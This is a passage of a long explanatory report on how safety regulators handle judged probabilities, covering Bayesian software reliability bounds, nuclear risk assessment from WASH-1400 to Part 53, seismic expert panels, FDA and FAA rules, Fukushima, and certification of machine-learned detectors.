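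A single failure invalidates the argument, because it shows that the software has a fault, and the assessor has said nothing useful about how often faulty software fails. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since engineers do withdraw a supposedly fault-free product after a failure and look for the cause. If software caused the JetBlue A320's sudden dive in October 2025, nobody could still claim that version L104 might be fault-free, even though the aircraft landed safely.

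### The general solution and two warnings

For years, researchers solved these problems one at a time. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a solution for a whole class of them. The assessor divides the range of failure probabilities into as many bands as she likes and states how likely the true value is to fall in each. After the system has handled some number of demands, possibly with failures, she wants the lowest justifiable chance that it will handle the next m correctly.

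In the worst prior, each band's probability sits at a single point, so the analyst only has to find one point per band. If there have been no failures, the points gather around one critical value, as z did in the earlier example. Bands below that value have their probability at the upper end, and bands above it have theirs at the lower end.

An ordinary prior can add a lot to an assessor's confidence without anyone noticing. In one comparison in the paper, an assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99 per cent sure that the next 46 will succeed. She needs 46,861, about ten times as many, if she keeps only three numbers from that prior: the probabilities that the system fails less than once in a million demands, between once in a million and once in 10,000, or more often. The difference comes from the shape of the prior inside these three bands, for which she may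 have had no evidence. A failure also lowers her confidence much more if she has stated very little. With only two bands, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of success to zero, however many successes surround it.

Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. In the 1,000-demand example, the worst place to put the doubtful 20 per cent was at a failure probability of about 1 in 900 when the claim concerned the next single demand. For the next 10,000 demands it is about 1 in 3,800, because a rarer failure is more likely to have stayed hidden so far and still has time to appear. If the assessor reused the first prior for the longer period, she would report an 83 per cent chance of survival, when the worst case is 77 per cent. An authority that receives a "conservative" prior from an applicant therefore has to check which claim it is conservative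 for.

They also warn that small departures from independent failures can matter a great deal. The calculations so far assume that a failure on one demand makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. But an aircraft in a storm or a program with corrupted memory may fail several times in a row. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the chance of failing right after a failure can differ from the overall chance. If a system fails on 1 per cent of demands independently, it has a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 in a row. If the failures come in bursts of two on average, that chance rises to 0.6 per cent, and with bursts of ten it is 36 per cent. A long record without failures is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability when failures come in bursts.

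Salako and Zhao found that testing is futile for an assessor who allows for this but starts with too little confidence, because even a good result will eventually make her less sure that the system is reliable enough. They also found that, in some cases, a run without failures gives her less confidence than a run with a few. This is because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in bursts, while a run without failures provides little evidence about that.

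### Intervals and other measures of confidence

An assessor who can't settle on 80 per cent might prefer to say "between 70 and 95". Flage and colleagues discuss such interval probabilities and report that risk analysts have not broadly accepted them. The assessor has to justify two numbers instead of one, and many find it hard to say what the interval means, even though intervals are meant to suit weak knowledge. Intervals work better when experts disagree about one identifiable quantity. If they agree how often a relay fails at each temperature, but not how hot its cabinet gets, they can calculate the failure probability for the coolest and the hottest plausible cabinet and agree on the range between the two results.

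Salako and Muhammad propose intervals as a next step for their method. An interval makes no difference in the simple bound, which uses only the lower end, so "between 70 and 95 per cent" gives the same result as "at least 70 per cent".

Weak statements appeal to an authority because it has to satisfy people who disagree. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) cites Manski's 1995 argument about empirical research. People who disagree about which assumptions are right can still agree on what follows from weak ones, but they must accept weaker conclusions. The applicant's engineers and the assessor might never agree on a full prior, yet both might accept "at least 80 per cent".

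Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole safety case, step by step, from confidence in each piece of evidence. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon checked five ways of expressing confidence, including integrity levels and probability distributions, against ten requirements and found that none suited every use. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) found implausible results for nine of the 12 calculation techniques they reviewed (Pasman and Rogers mistakenly say all 12). The calculations often hid missing evidence. If a technique averages over 21 hazards, a safety case with perfect evidence for 20 and none for the last still scores 95 per cent. Only two of the techniques had any empirical support, from an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts.

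In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) responded with a method that they say avoids those counterexamples. They had previously multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, or added up the doubts. With 100 claims at 99 per cent each, multiplying gives 37 per cent confidence and adding the doubts gives zero, so they no longer recommend either for general use. The new method accounts for what each claim contributes, so two different kinds of evidence for the same point can raise confidence instead of lowering it. The starting figures remain subjective judgements, and Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to check the logic of the argument before calculating anything.

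Graydon and Holloway's review didn't cover conservative Bayesian inference, and their main complaint wouldn't apply to it. Its results follow by proof from the assessor's inputs, so the dispute is over those inputs instead.

### What the authority still takes on trust

The inputs that matter in the simple bound are pL and qH. pL is the probability that the applicant's safety claim is right. It is still a degree of belief, but assessors can partly check it against experience. By the rule for failure-free tests, supporting 99 per cent confidence takes about 300 comparable safety claims, none of which has turned out wrong, and supporting 90 per cent takes about 30. Few industries have 300 comparable systems, and a wrong claim may go unnoticed for decades. Even so, assessors can have useful experience of how often such claims turn out to be right.

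The data are mostly missing. Bishop and colleagues ask companies and regulators to find out how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. For fault-free software, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest looking at a developer's earlier products, or at the share of faults that a method of checking usually catches. Both methods are difficult because nobody can be sure an old product had no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo propose treating a product with a long clean record as having a failure probability close to zero instead of exactly zero, which still gives useful bounds. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment to test whether confidence gained from following standards predicts failure-free operation.

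An authority could publish one value of pL for each integrity level, as banking supervisors do with their coefficients, instead of accepting each applicant's own. Rushby has suggested estimating such values by asking experts about groups of the aviation objectives, but the results would still be subjective probabilities.

The limit qH is harder to defend, because the bound treats it as certain. Three thousand failure-free test flights support 1 in 1,000 with only 95 per cent confidence. If the assessor admits the other 5 per cent and allows that the system might then fail every time, the bound becomes

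0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5 in 10,000

This is 50 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from a possibility she gave a 1 in 2,000 chance. She can reply that a system that always fails would not have survived a single test flight, and operating experience soon rules out such extremes. But before the first flight, she can't get a low bound without being completely sure of something.

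Even a well-supported bound may not help the applicant. A bound of 1 in 100,000 per flight doesn't meet a target of 1 in a billion, and the method offers no way to close the gap before service. Bishop and colleagues point out that regulators already act as if claims might be wrong, by monitoring new systems and introducing them in small numbers, but the official figures leave out this doubt. If the claim of 1 in a billion per flight is right, the chance of a catastrophic failure in a new type's first 10,000 flights is 1 in 100,000. If an assessor is 99 per cent sure of the claim, and sure only that the chance per flight is no worse than 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong, they can't rule out a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophic failure in those 10,000 flights.

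## Where have authorities accepted judged probabilities, and on what terms?

American nuclear regulators have used judged probabilities for about fifty years. They started with a study and withdrew their support for its main result within four years, but they kept its method and gradually gave it a larger role in licensing. Regulators of medical trials and rocket launches also accept judged probabilities, on their own terms.

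### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which capped nuclear operators' liability. The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led it. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes an official named Hanauer asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent.

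The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975. Rasmussen's team, which carried out the study, couldn't estimate the probability of a core melt by counting past ones, because no commercial reactor had had one. Even by 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years. By the rule for failure-free tests, that record supports an upper bound of 1 in 100 per year on the probability of a core melt in a reactor.

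Instead, the analysts drew event trees, which trace what might follow a mishap such as a broken pipe, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pump fails to start one time in 100, and the operators fail to start it by hand one time in 10. The core then melts by this route once in a million years. The pump figure can come from test records, but the operator figure is probably someone's judgement. If the operators really fail half the time, the core melts by this route once in 200,000 years.

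Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of many such sequences to get its figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and thought the result might be wrong by a factor of five.

### Judgement in the steps of a calculation

Some members of Congress distrusted the study, particularly its summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the use of subjective probabilities "necessary and appropriate", because without them the study could not have produced any failure probabilities. They said analysts must clearly identify every such probability and define the limits within which it is valid.

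They compared experienced engineers with racecourse handicappers, whose odds closely match the results in the long run. But handicappers get results every day, and few engineers get such feedback about rare failures. Lewis and colleagues recognised part of this problem. Nobody had any experience of the steel vessel that holds a reactor's core failing, so they asked for extra caution with any result that depended heavily on an estimate made without such experience. They also pointed out that judgement supplied only some of the steps in estimating the chance of a core melt, and that nobody had guessed the overall figure, as NASA's experts had for failure of the Shuttle's boosters.

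Their harshest criticism concerned the way the analysts had combined two guesses. A boiling-water reactor shuts down when control rods enter its core. The study put the chance that one rod fails at 1 in 10,000, and the analysts needed the chance that three neighbouring rods fail together. If the rods fail independently, this is 1 in 10,000 cubed, or one in a trillion. If one rod failure in 100 disables all three, it is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. The analysts treated these as lower and upper bounds, and took the square root of their product:

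√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion

An ordinary average of the same two figures is about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues saw no good reason for the analysts' choice and wrote that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". When data are this scarce, they preferred to state only the bounds, unless these were absurdly wide.

They also thought an analysis by the NRC's staff had handled shutdown failures much better. A test at an American-designed reactor in Germany had found the shutdown system out of order, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. If such a fault stays hidden for two weeks, the system is unavailable for about 6 of every 100,000 hours. That failure probability is four to five times as high as the study's.

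The reviewers couldn't tell whether the study's core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure its range of error was too narrow. Rasmussen's team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. In the boiling-water reactor studied, an automatic pump trip cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt tenfold, but many of the other 98 reactors lacked one.

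One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than the limit set by experience. If he was right, nobody in 1978 could have been highly confident of a figure far below 1 in 100 per year.

The industry's defenders thought the study had overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error range was too narrow by a factor of 13. According to *Science and Its Limits*, Rasmussen argued that the core-melt figure might be wrong by a factor of about ten. The rate in the later accident record is four times the study's figure, which is within even the study's original error range.

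### The NRC keeps the method

When the NRC published the study, it announced that someone living near a nuclear plant had one chance in five billion per year of dying in a reactor accident. In January 1979 its chairman told Congress in a new policy statement that the NRC had withdrawn its support for the study's summary and no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable (Hendrie, 1979). From then on, its staff could send out copies of the study only with the critics' report.

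The NRC still wanted to use the method more widely. It allowed its staff to compare accident sequences or alternative designs. They could estimate a subsystem's failure probability only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis. They were not allowed to make the study's figures the main basis for any regulatory decision.

A comparison of risks can be right even when errors make the absolute figures wrong. If an analyst sets the probability of operator error ten times too low in every sequence that depends on operators, the ranking of those sequences doesn't change. But sequences that don't depend on operators will look more important than they are, so a comparison can mislead if errors of judgement affect some sequences more than others.

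Ten weeks after the policy statement, the accident at Three Mile Island began when a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. Cunningham, who advised one of the NRC's commissioners, writes in *Considerations of Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision Making* that the accident investigations highlighted the value of the study's method, and that by the late 1980s every operating American plant was using it to look for weaknesses. The successor to the Reactor Safety Study covered five plants, and the NRC arranged a peer review of it.

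### Risk-informed, not risk-based

In 1995 the NRC told its staff to use probabilistic risk assessment more, as far as methods and data allowed, and in a way that complemented its "deterministic" requirements. Under those requirements, the regulator chooses a set of accidents that a plant must withstand, and the applicant uses cautious calculations to show that it would. The plant must also have safety margins, meaning it should be stronger than it is expected to need to be, and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection such as sealed fuel, a containment building and an emergency plan.

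These requirements don't state probabilities, but Cunningham says past decisions about how strong an earthquake a plant must withstand reflected some perception of how likely such an earthquake was.

George Apostolakis, who regards every probability as a degree of belief, defended combining calculated risk with traditional requirements. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), he calls this approach "risk-informed". The calculated number is one input to the decision, and the traditional requirements remain largely intact. In a "risk-based" system, the applicant would pass or fail on that number alone.

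His case rests mainly on what analysts discover while doing the analysis. Engineers had used a traditional method to list 313 ways in which the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units could fail, and had marked 106 as critical. A probabilistic analysis attributed 99 per cent of the risk of losing the Shuttle through these units to only 20 scenarios, two of which were not among the 106. At a chemical weapons incinerator in Utah, an analysis during construction showed that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock, so the builders added a vent and the operators limited how long anything could stay there. These findings are useful even if the calculated probabilities are fairly inaccurate.

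Apostolakis admits that analysts handle several important causes of accidents poorly or not at all, including mistaken actions by operators during an accident, failures of digital software, a poor safety culture, and errors in design and manufacture. For software, he recommends traditional remedies such as extensive testing and diverse systems. He also insists that independent experts review an analysis before anyone bases a decision on it.

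Apostolakis disagrees with critics who say that a very uncertain result is useless. He argues that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that decisions are better when people can see it. His argument is convincing when the analysis only adds protection, but less so when a plant owner uses the analysis to remove a requirement, which American rules formally began to allow in 1998.

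Under one fire-protection rule that Cunningham describes, an owner may change a plant without prior approval if the change adds less than one in ten million to the yearly chance of core damage and less than one in 100 million to the yearly chance of a large early release of radioactivity. The owner must also preserve defence in depth and sufficient safety margins. If the analysis understates the added core-damage risk tenfold, the true increase is up to one in a million per year. That is 2 per cent of a starting risk of 1 in 20,000 per year, but 100 such changes would triple the starting risk.

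The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives a reason to worry about errors of this size. Two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, have the same design and the same operator. According to the first calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio was two. The group, a long-standing critic of the industry, objected that the NRC was letting owners cut tests and inspections based on such results. Apostolakis was not neutral either, since he sat on the NRC's safety advisory committee and later became a commissioner.

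### Standard priors

Bier (1999), in *Challenges to the Acceptance of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, names two main obstacles to acceptance. Analysts rely extensively on subjective judgement, so regulators need guidance on how to use the results. Analysts also have trouble with human performance, which includes management and organisation as well as operators' mistakes.

Bier suggests that researchers might develop "robust" or "reference" priors to reduce the reliance on judgement. If everyone starts from the same standard prior, applicants with the same data get the same answer. Suppose the authority's prior for an emergency pump is equivalent to 2 failures in 1,000 starts, based on records from the whole industry. A plant whose pump has started 200 times without failing would have to use a failure probability of 2 ÷ 1,200, or 1 in 600. If the plant could choose its own prior, equivalent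 to 2 failures in 10,000 starts, the same record would give a probability of 1 in 5,100.

A standard prior stops an applicant from gaining an advantage by being optimistic. It may still be wrong for a particular plant, whose pump might be better or worse than the industry average. It also works only where the industry has relevant records, and there are none for the first reactor of a new type. Standard priors don't address Bier's second obstacle either, because if an analyst leaves out bad management, there is no prior for it to standardise.

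### American reactor rules in 2026

The newest American licensing rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes them as optional, so applicants can still use the older rules. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), probabilistic risk assessment largely complements other requirements under the older rules, but is central to safety classification, emergency planning and security planning under the new ones. Under Part 53, applicants propose their own risk measures and the targets for them.

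The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) requires the applicant to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic risk evaluation or a combination of the two, and to update it at least every five years. The NRC must find the proposed risk targets acceptable.

Part 53 also keeps a test that doesn't depend on an accident's probability. The applicant must assume that certain severe accidents happen and show that a person at the edge of the site would receive no more than 250 millisieverts of radiation in any two hours. In doing so, the applicant must use cautious assumptions and count only on equipment classed as safety-related. The plant must have defence in depth "to compensate for uncertainties", and for the other accidents in the analysis the applicant may not rely on a single safeguard,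 "no matter how robust". Even if an engineer calculates that a valve will fail only once in a billion years, the plant still needs another layer of protection.

American reactor licensing is changing quickly, and judged probabilities are gaining influence over it while one of the bodies that can question them is losing some of its work. In July 2026, Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reported a further proposal of 553 pages. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a rule, announced in November, that narrows the work of the independent committee on which Apostolakis had served. The committee is to concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those that are "truly novel or noteworthy". First-of-a-kind designs stay within its scope, and NRC staff still review every application.

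### Earthquakes and the SSHAC procedure

Nuclear regulators use their most elaborate procedure for expert judgement in earthquake studies. Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so specialists disagree about where they can happen and how hard the ground would shake. In the 1980s a government laboratory and an industry institute separately studied the same plants and produced very different average hazard estimates. One expert's unusual view strongly influenced the laboratory's average.

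If four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 4,800, and 96 per cent of it comes from the fifth expert. Leaving that expert out lowers the estimate to 1 in 100,000, so the result depends almost entirely on who is on the panel.

The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published a remedy in 1997. Robert Budnitz of the Lewis group chaired the committee, and Apostolakis was also a member. It concluded that many of the problems came from how people had run the studies, not from seismology. Its procedure has four levels, from a small team that reads the literature to a large panel with a facilitator. New nuclear plants usually need one of the top two levels.

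At those levels, resource experts present data and proponent experts argue for a particular theory, such as the existence of an active fault. Evaluators question both groups at public workshops and then build the model. They must set aside the theories they favour and represent what the committee called the centre, body and range of informed opinion.

The evaluators record disagreement in a logic tree, with a weighted branch for each defensible view. They might give a weight of 0.7 to a theory under which damaging shaking happens once in 20,000 years, and 0.3 to one under which it happens once in 2,000 years. The weighted average rate is once in about 5,400 years, but the report also shows both results separately. The weights are subjective probabilities, and the evaluators have to justify them in writing.

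A panel of peer reviewers attends from the start and checks whether the evaluators considered all the relevant data and theories, and whether the written reasons support the weights. The reviewers comment while the team can still make changes, and at the end they state whether they are satisfied. They can confirm that the team didn't ignore a serious view or give it a weight without a reason, but not that the average is right, because they have no record of earthquakes long enough to test it.

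### Medical trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010. A manufacturer can start from a prior that reflects what was known before the trial, and may then need fewer patients.

The FDA prefers priors based on data, such as earlier trials, foreign studies or patient registries. It doesn't forbid priors based on expert opinion, but warns that approval may be harder to get if its advisers disagree with the opinion. The manufacturer proposes the prior and should agree on it with the FDA before the trial starts, so that nobody can choose a prior to suit the results.

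Suppose an implant worked in 180 of 200 patients in an earlier study and in 80 of 100 in the new trial. Adding the two together gives a success rate of 87 per cent. The FDA's reviewers might object that surgeons in the first study were unusually skilled, and agree to count it as only 50 patients, 45 of them successes. The combined rate is then 125 out of 150, or 83 per cent. The discount is a judgement, but both sides have to agree on it before either knows whom it will favour.

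The FDA also expects the manufacturer to simulate the planned trial many times and report how often an ineffective device would pass. If an overconfident prior would let an ineffective implant pass in 30 per cent of the simulated trials, the reviewers can reject the design without arguing about what anyone believes.

In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drugs and biological products. The agency again expects the company to justify its prior and discuss it with the agency in advance. Both guidance documents deal with a much easier problem than reactor safety, because data from a trial with hundreds of patients can outweigh a moderately bad prior within a year or two.

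### New rockets

A company that wants to launch a rocket from the United States must show the FAA that the public will be safe, which requires estimating the probability that the rocket will fail. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the company must take account of all earlier flights of vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. After two flights, the estimate must include the rocket's own record in a statistically valid way.

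An older version of the rules required analysts to estimate a new rocket's failure probability from the record of similar vehicles, using the upper end of a 60 per cent confidence interval. If 4 of 10 comparable rockets had failed, the analyst had to assume a failure probability of about 58 per cent. The FAA could adjust the figure for the company's experience. The calculation did not include engineers' beliefs about how reliable the new design was, although someone still had to decide which rockets were comparable.

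A rocket that will probably fail can still get a licence, because the limit applies to harm to the public, not to the rocket. The expected number of public casualties must not exceed 0.0001 per launch. If a failure would cause 0.0001 casualties on average, a 58 per cent probability of failure gives an expected 0.000058 casualties, which is within the limit. Even a 100 per cent probability would just meet it. To protect the public, the company keeps people out of the danger area, flies over the ocean and may have to destroy a rocket that strays.

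### Terms that these cases share

| Judged quantity | Who settles it | What protects people if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps in a reactor accident | The applicant's analysts, subject to NRC review | Assumed accidents, safety margins, layers of defence |
| Earthquake hazard | Evaluators, with peer reviewers present | Safety margins, layers of defence |
| Prior for a device trial | The manufacturer and the FDA, before the trial | Data from new patients, monitoring after approval |
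| Failure of a new rocket | Rules based on similar rockets, with the FAA's review | Distance from the public, destruction of stray rockets |

In each case the applicant has to write down the reasons for the judged probability, and someone outside the applicant's company can reject it. A prescribed method also limits how freely the applicant can choose a convenient number. Reviewers can change an assumption and see how much the result changes, as with the discount for the implant study or the weights in a logic tree.

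The cases differ most in how soon experience corrects a mistake. A company that is wrong about its rocket will find out within a few launches, and data from new patients can correct a bad prior for an implant during the trial. A mistake about a reactor or an earthquake may stay hidden for the plant's life, so the safety of the people nearby depends much more on the layers of defence. Those layers help only if one event can't disable several of them.

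### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 8 metres higher than the site's protection hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The running reactors had shut down automatically after the earthquake, and emergency generators had started at all six units. The water then cut all alternating-current power at five of them. According to Cunningham, three reactors lost cooling over the next three days. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working, and the operators saved both that reactor and Unit 5 by connecting the generator to Unit 5 as well.

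Japan met only some of the terms for accepting judged probabilities, so the Fukushima disaster is an imperfect test of them. The plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated tsunami heights using a published method prepared by a committee of Japanese civil engineers, but many of the committee's members came from power companies. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a different assumption about where earthquakes could start and calculated a wave of 15.7 metres. The company asked for more study instead of raising its defences, and didn't give the regulator this result until a few days before the tsunami. A Japanese parliamentary commission called the accident "manmade" and found that the regulator had not been independent of the industry.

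Japan therefore had a prescribed method and expert advice but lacked a strong independent reviewer, and the operator had run a sensitivity check without acting on it. The layers of defence also shared a weakness, because a single flood could reach the generators, switchgear and pumps, so having several of each gave little extra protection. Unit 6's surviving generator was in a different location from most of the others and didn't need seawater for cooling.

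American analysts had made a related mistake in the Reactor Safety Study, which treated tsunamis as a negligible risk because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. That reasoning took the size of those waves for granted, although it was the uncertain part. Lewis and colleagues had said they were unconvinced by similar conclusions about fires and earthquakes. After Fukushima, the NRC told American plants to reassess their earthquake and flood hazards, and required those in the western states to use the SSHAC procedure.

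Switzerland is a better example of trust failing after people had followed the procedure. Its nuclear operators completed an earthquake study at the highest SSHAC level in 2004, using experts from several countries, and the regulator's reviewers followed the work. The study found a higher hazard than earlier ones. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, objected in 2005 that the method turned the experts' spread of opinion into an exaggerated hazard that didn't fit the record of past earthquakes. The operators paid for a second, refined study. The regulator then replaced that study's model of where earthquakes start with another, and set new hazard values in 2016.

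The first study's judged probabilities could have forced the operators to strengthen their plants, so this time the companies, not the regulator, found subjective numbers hard to accept. Both sides used the procedure's written record of each weight and the reasons for it to find where they disagreed, but they still took twelve years to get from the first result to a hazard value that the regulator would impose.

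## What changes when the system has learned its behaviour from data?

A pedestrian detector in a car has to find people in camera images, and nobody can write rules that cover every coat, posture and kind of light. Engineers use machine learning instead. They collect images in which someone has marked the pedestrians, and a computer adjusts a model until its answers match the marks as closely as possible. The model is usually a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. It makes mistakes often enough for an applicant to count them, which is rarely possible with flight software. But approval rules were written for software whose known mistakes engineers can remove.

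### Errors that recur and still have a rate

The network's weights usually stay fixed after training, so the same image always gets the same answer. If the detector misses a woman in a dark coat under a bridge, it will miss her again whenever the camera delivers that same image. Under the safety standards, this is a systematic failure. Yet engineers give the detector a failure rate, such as one miss per 1,000 pedestrians, much as they would for a relay that wears out.

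Rushby's argument about ordinary software already allows for a failure rate, since the circumstances that trigger a bug arise by chance. Learned systems differ in what engineers can do about an error once they find it. In an ordinary program they can correct it, and the car industry's ISO 26262 standard expects them to. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* describes how BMW and its partners assessed a self-driving system. In it, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) consider this rule unsuitable for functions that recognise objects. More training can make misses rarer, but thorough testing will always find some.

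In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a French working group with members from Airbus, Renault and the railway company SNCF points out the same gap (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021). ISO 26262 covers random errors in hardware but only systematic errors in software, while learned functions have both. The group distinguishes three cases. If a function's error rate is far above the acceptable risk, stricter development won't help, and another part of the system has to catch the errors. If the two are about equal, the function's errors and ordinary programming mistakes together have to stay within the acceptable risk. If the error rate is far below the acceptable risk, the existing standards are enough.

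Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. A dictionary may define a pedestrian as a person on foot, which leaves out wheelchair users. "Person" includes them, but doesn't specify which patterns of pixels a computer should classify as people. Delseny and colleagues therefore treat the training images as part of the specification. If those images show few wheelchairs, the detector may miss wheelchair users without breaking any written requirement.

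For rare or unknown events, the group also considered the subjective interpretation of probability the most appropriate for a safety analysis, and it wanted every assessment to state which interpretation it uses. Like Watson, it saw probability as a tool for building an argument. These are the views of engineers and researchers, and no authority has adopted them as a rule.

### From test images to failures per hour

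Tests of a learned function measure errors per image, but safety limits usually apply per hour. To convert between them, an engineer needs to know how often there is something to detect. Delseny and colleagues assume one obstacle a minute in a city and one an hour in the countryside. A detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 would then miss one about every 17 hours in the city and every 1,000 hours in the countryside.

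Engineers at the train maker Alstom report that the target accuracy for AI models is typically 80 to 99 per cent (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026, in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*). If a train meets an obstacle twice a day, a detector that finds 99 per cent of them misses one every 50 days on average. Integrity level 3 allows at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or more than 1,100 years. The engineers say railways currently use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical.

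The conversion also assumes that the function makes errors as often in service as in the test. Theorems in learning theory limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, but they need a great deal of data. In an example from Delseny and colleagues, keeping this difference to 1 in 100,000 for a fairly complex network requires about 10¹⁵ training examples, which would take 32 years to collect at a million a second.

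Testing on images that the developers never used in training avoids this problem. By the rule for failure-free tests, 300,000 such images without an error support an error rate of 1 in 100,000, however complex the network is. But the images must contain the same mixture of weather, light and people as the system will meet on the road. Theorems about learning make the same assumption, so the harder question, as with ordinary software, is whether test conditions match those in use.

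An applicant can make the match easier by restricting the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions engineers design it for. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of a model that inspects photographs of welds. Experts set limits on image brightness and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and displaced by up to 5 millimetres. A factory can enforce such limits, but a railway can't prevent snow from falling on the line. Software can compare incoming images with the training images and raise an alarm if they differ too much, but Delseny and colleagues warn that nobody can yet guarantee that these monitors are reliable.

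Many networks also attach a score to each answer, such as 0.98 for "pedestrian". An assessor can't take this score as the chance that the answer is right, even though it looks like a degree of belief. Small, deliberate changes to an image can produce a wrong answer with a high score. Developers can adjust the scores against a further set of examples so that they match observed frequencies better, but the accuracy of the adjusted scores again depends on how well those examples represent the conditions in which the system will be used.

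### Braband's failure budget

Jens Braband wrote about approval again three years after his remark about subjective probabilities. He and Hendrik Schäbe proposed treating a learned function's errors like random failures and counting them towards the random failures that the integrity level allows (Braband and Schäbe, 2020, *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*).

They work through a very simple function, which sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurements of each kind follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The function learns the average and spread of each curve from examples and puts a cut-off between them. Suppose that calling a "left" object "right" is dangerous. At integrity level 1, the probability of failure on demand may be at most 0.1, and Braband and Schäbe divide it up as follows:

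| Source of failure | Share of the allowance |
| --- | --- |
| Hardware | 0.05 |
| "Left" objects on the wrong side of the cut-off | 0.025 |
| Average estimated wrongly from the examples | 0.0125 |
| Spread estimated wrongly from the examples | 0.0125 |

The last two rows come from confidence limits. The engineer calculates the dangerous error using pessimistic values for the average and spread, then adds the probability that the true values are even worse. Braband and Schäbe note that this second step is Bayesian and needs a prior. A quarter of the allowance therefore goes to the kind of probability that Braband had called hard to deal with in approval.

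The example is much easier than a real one because the engineer knows that the curves are normal. Even so, the assumption matters more at stricter levels. At level 4, the total allowance on demand is 0.0001. If the engineer divides it in the same proportions, only one "left" object in 40,000 may fall beyond the cut-off, so the cut-off must lie about four times the spread from the average. A sample of 1,000 objects will almost certainly contain none that far out, so the figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve, not from the data.

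Braband and Schäbe offer no complete method for a camera image, which has thousands of measurements and no known curve. They challenge other researchers to give a safety argument for a function that sorts points on a plane into two classes, using assumptions that someone can check in practice. They write that without such an argument, at least some kinds of AI are unusable in safety-related systems. The alternative is to add a simple conventional system that checks every dangerous decision and can block it, so that safety no longer depends on the learned function.

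### BMW's traffic-jam system

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drove the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It was a Level 3 system, so the driver could look away from the road but had to take over when asked. In a Level 2 system, the driver has to keep watching. BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving* announced that BMW was the first carmaker to get approval for combining the two levels in one vehicle.

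Werling and colleagues say that their framework underpinned the system's development and approval. They begin with an acceptance criterion based on human drivers. In their example, manual driving in comparable traffic causes 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours. The automated system has to do better than this by a chosen safety factor. (They picked the numbers in their examples for clarity, so these are not BMW's actual results.)

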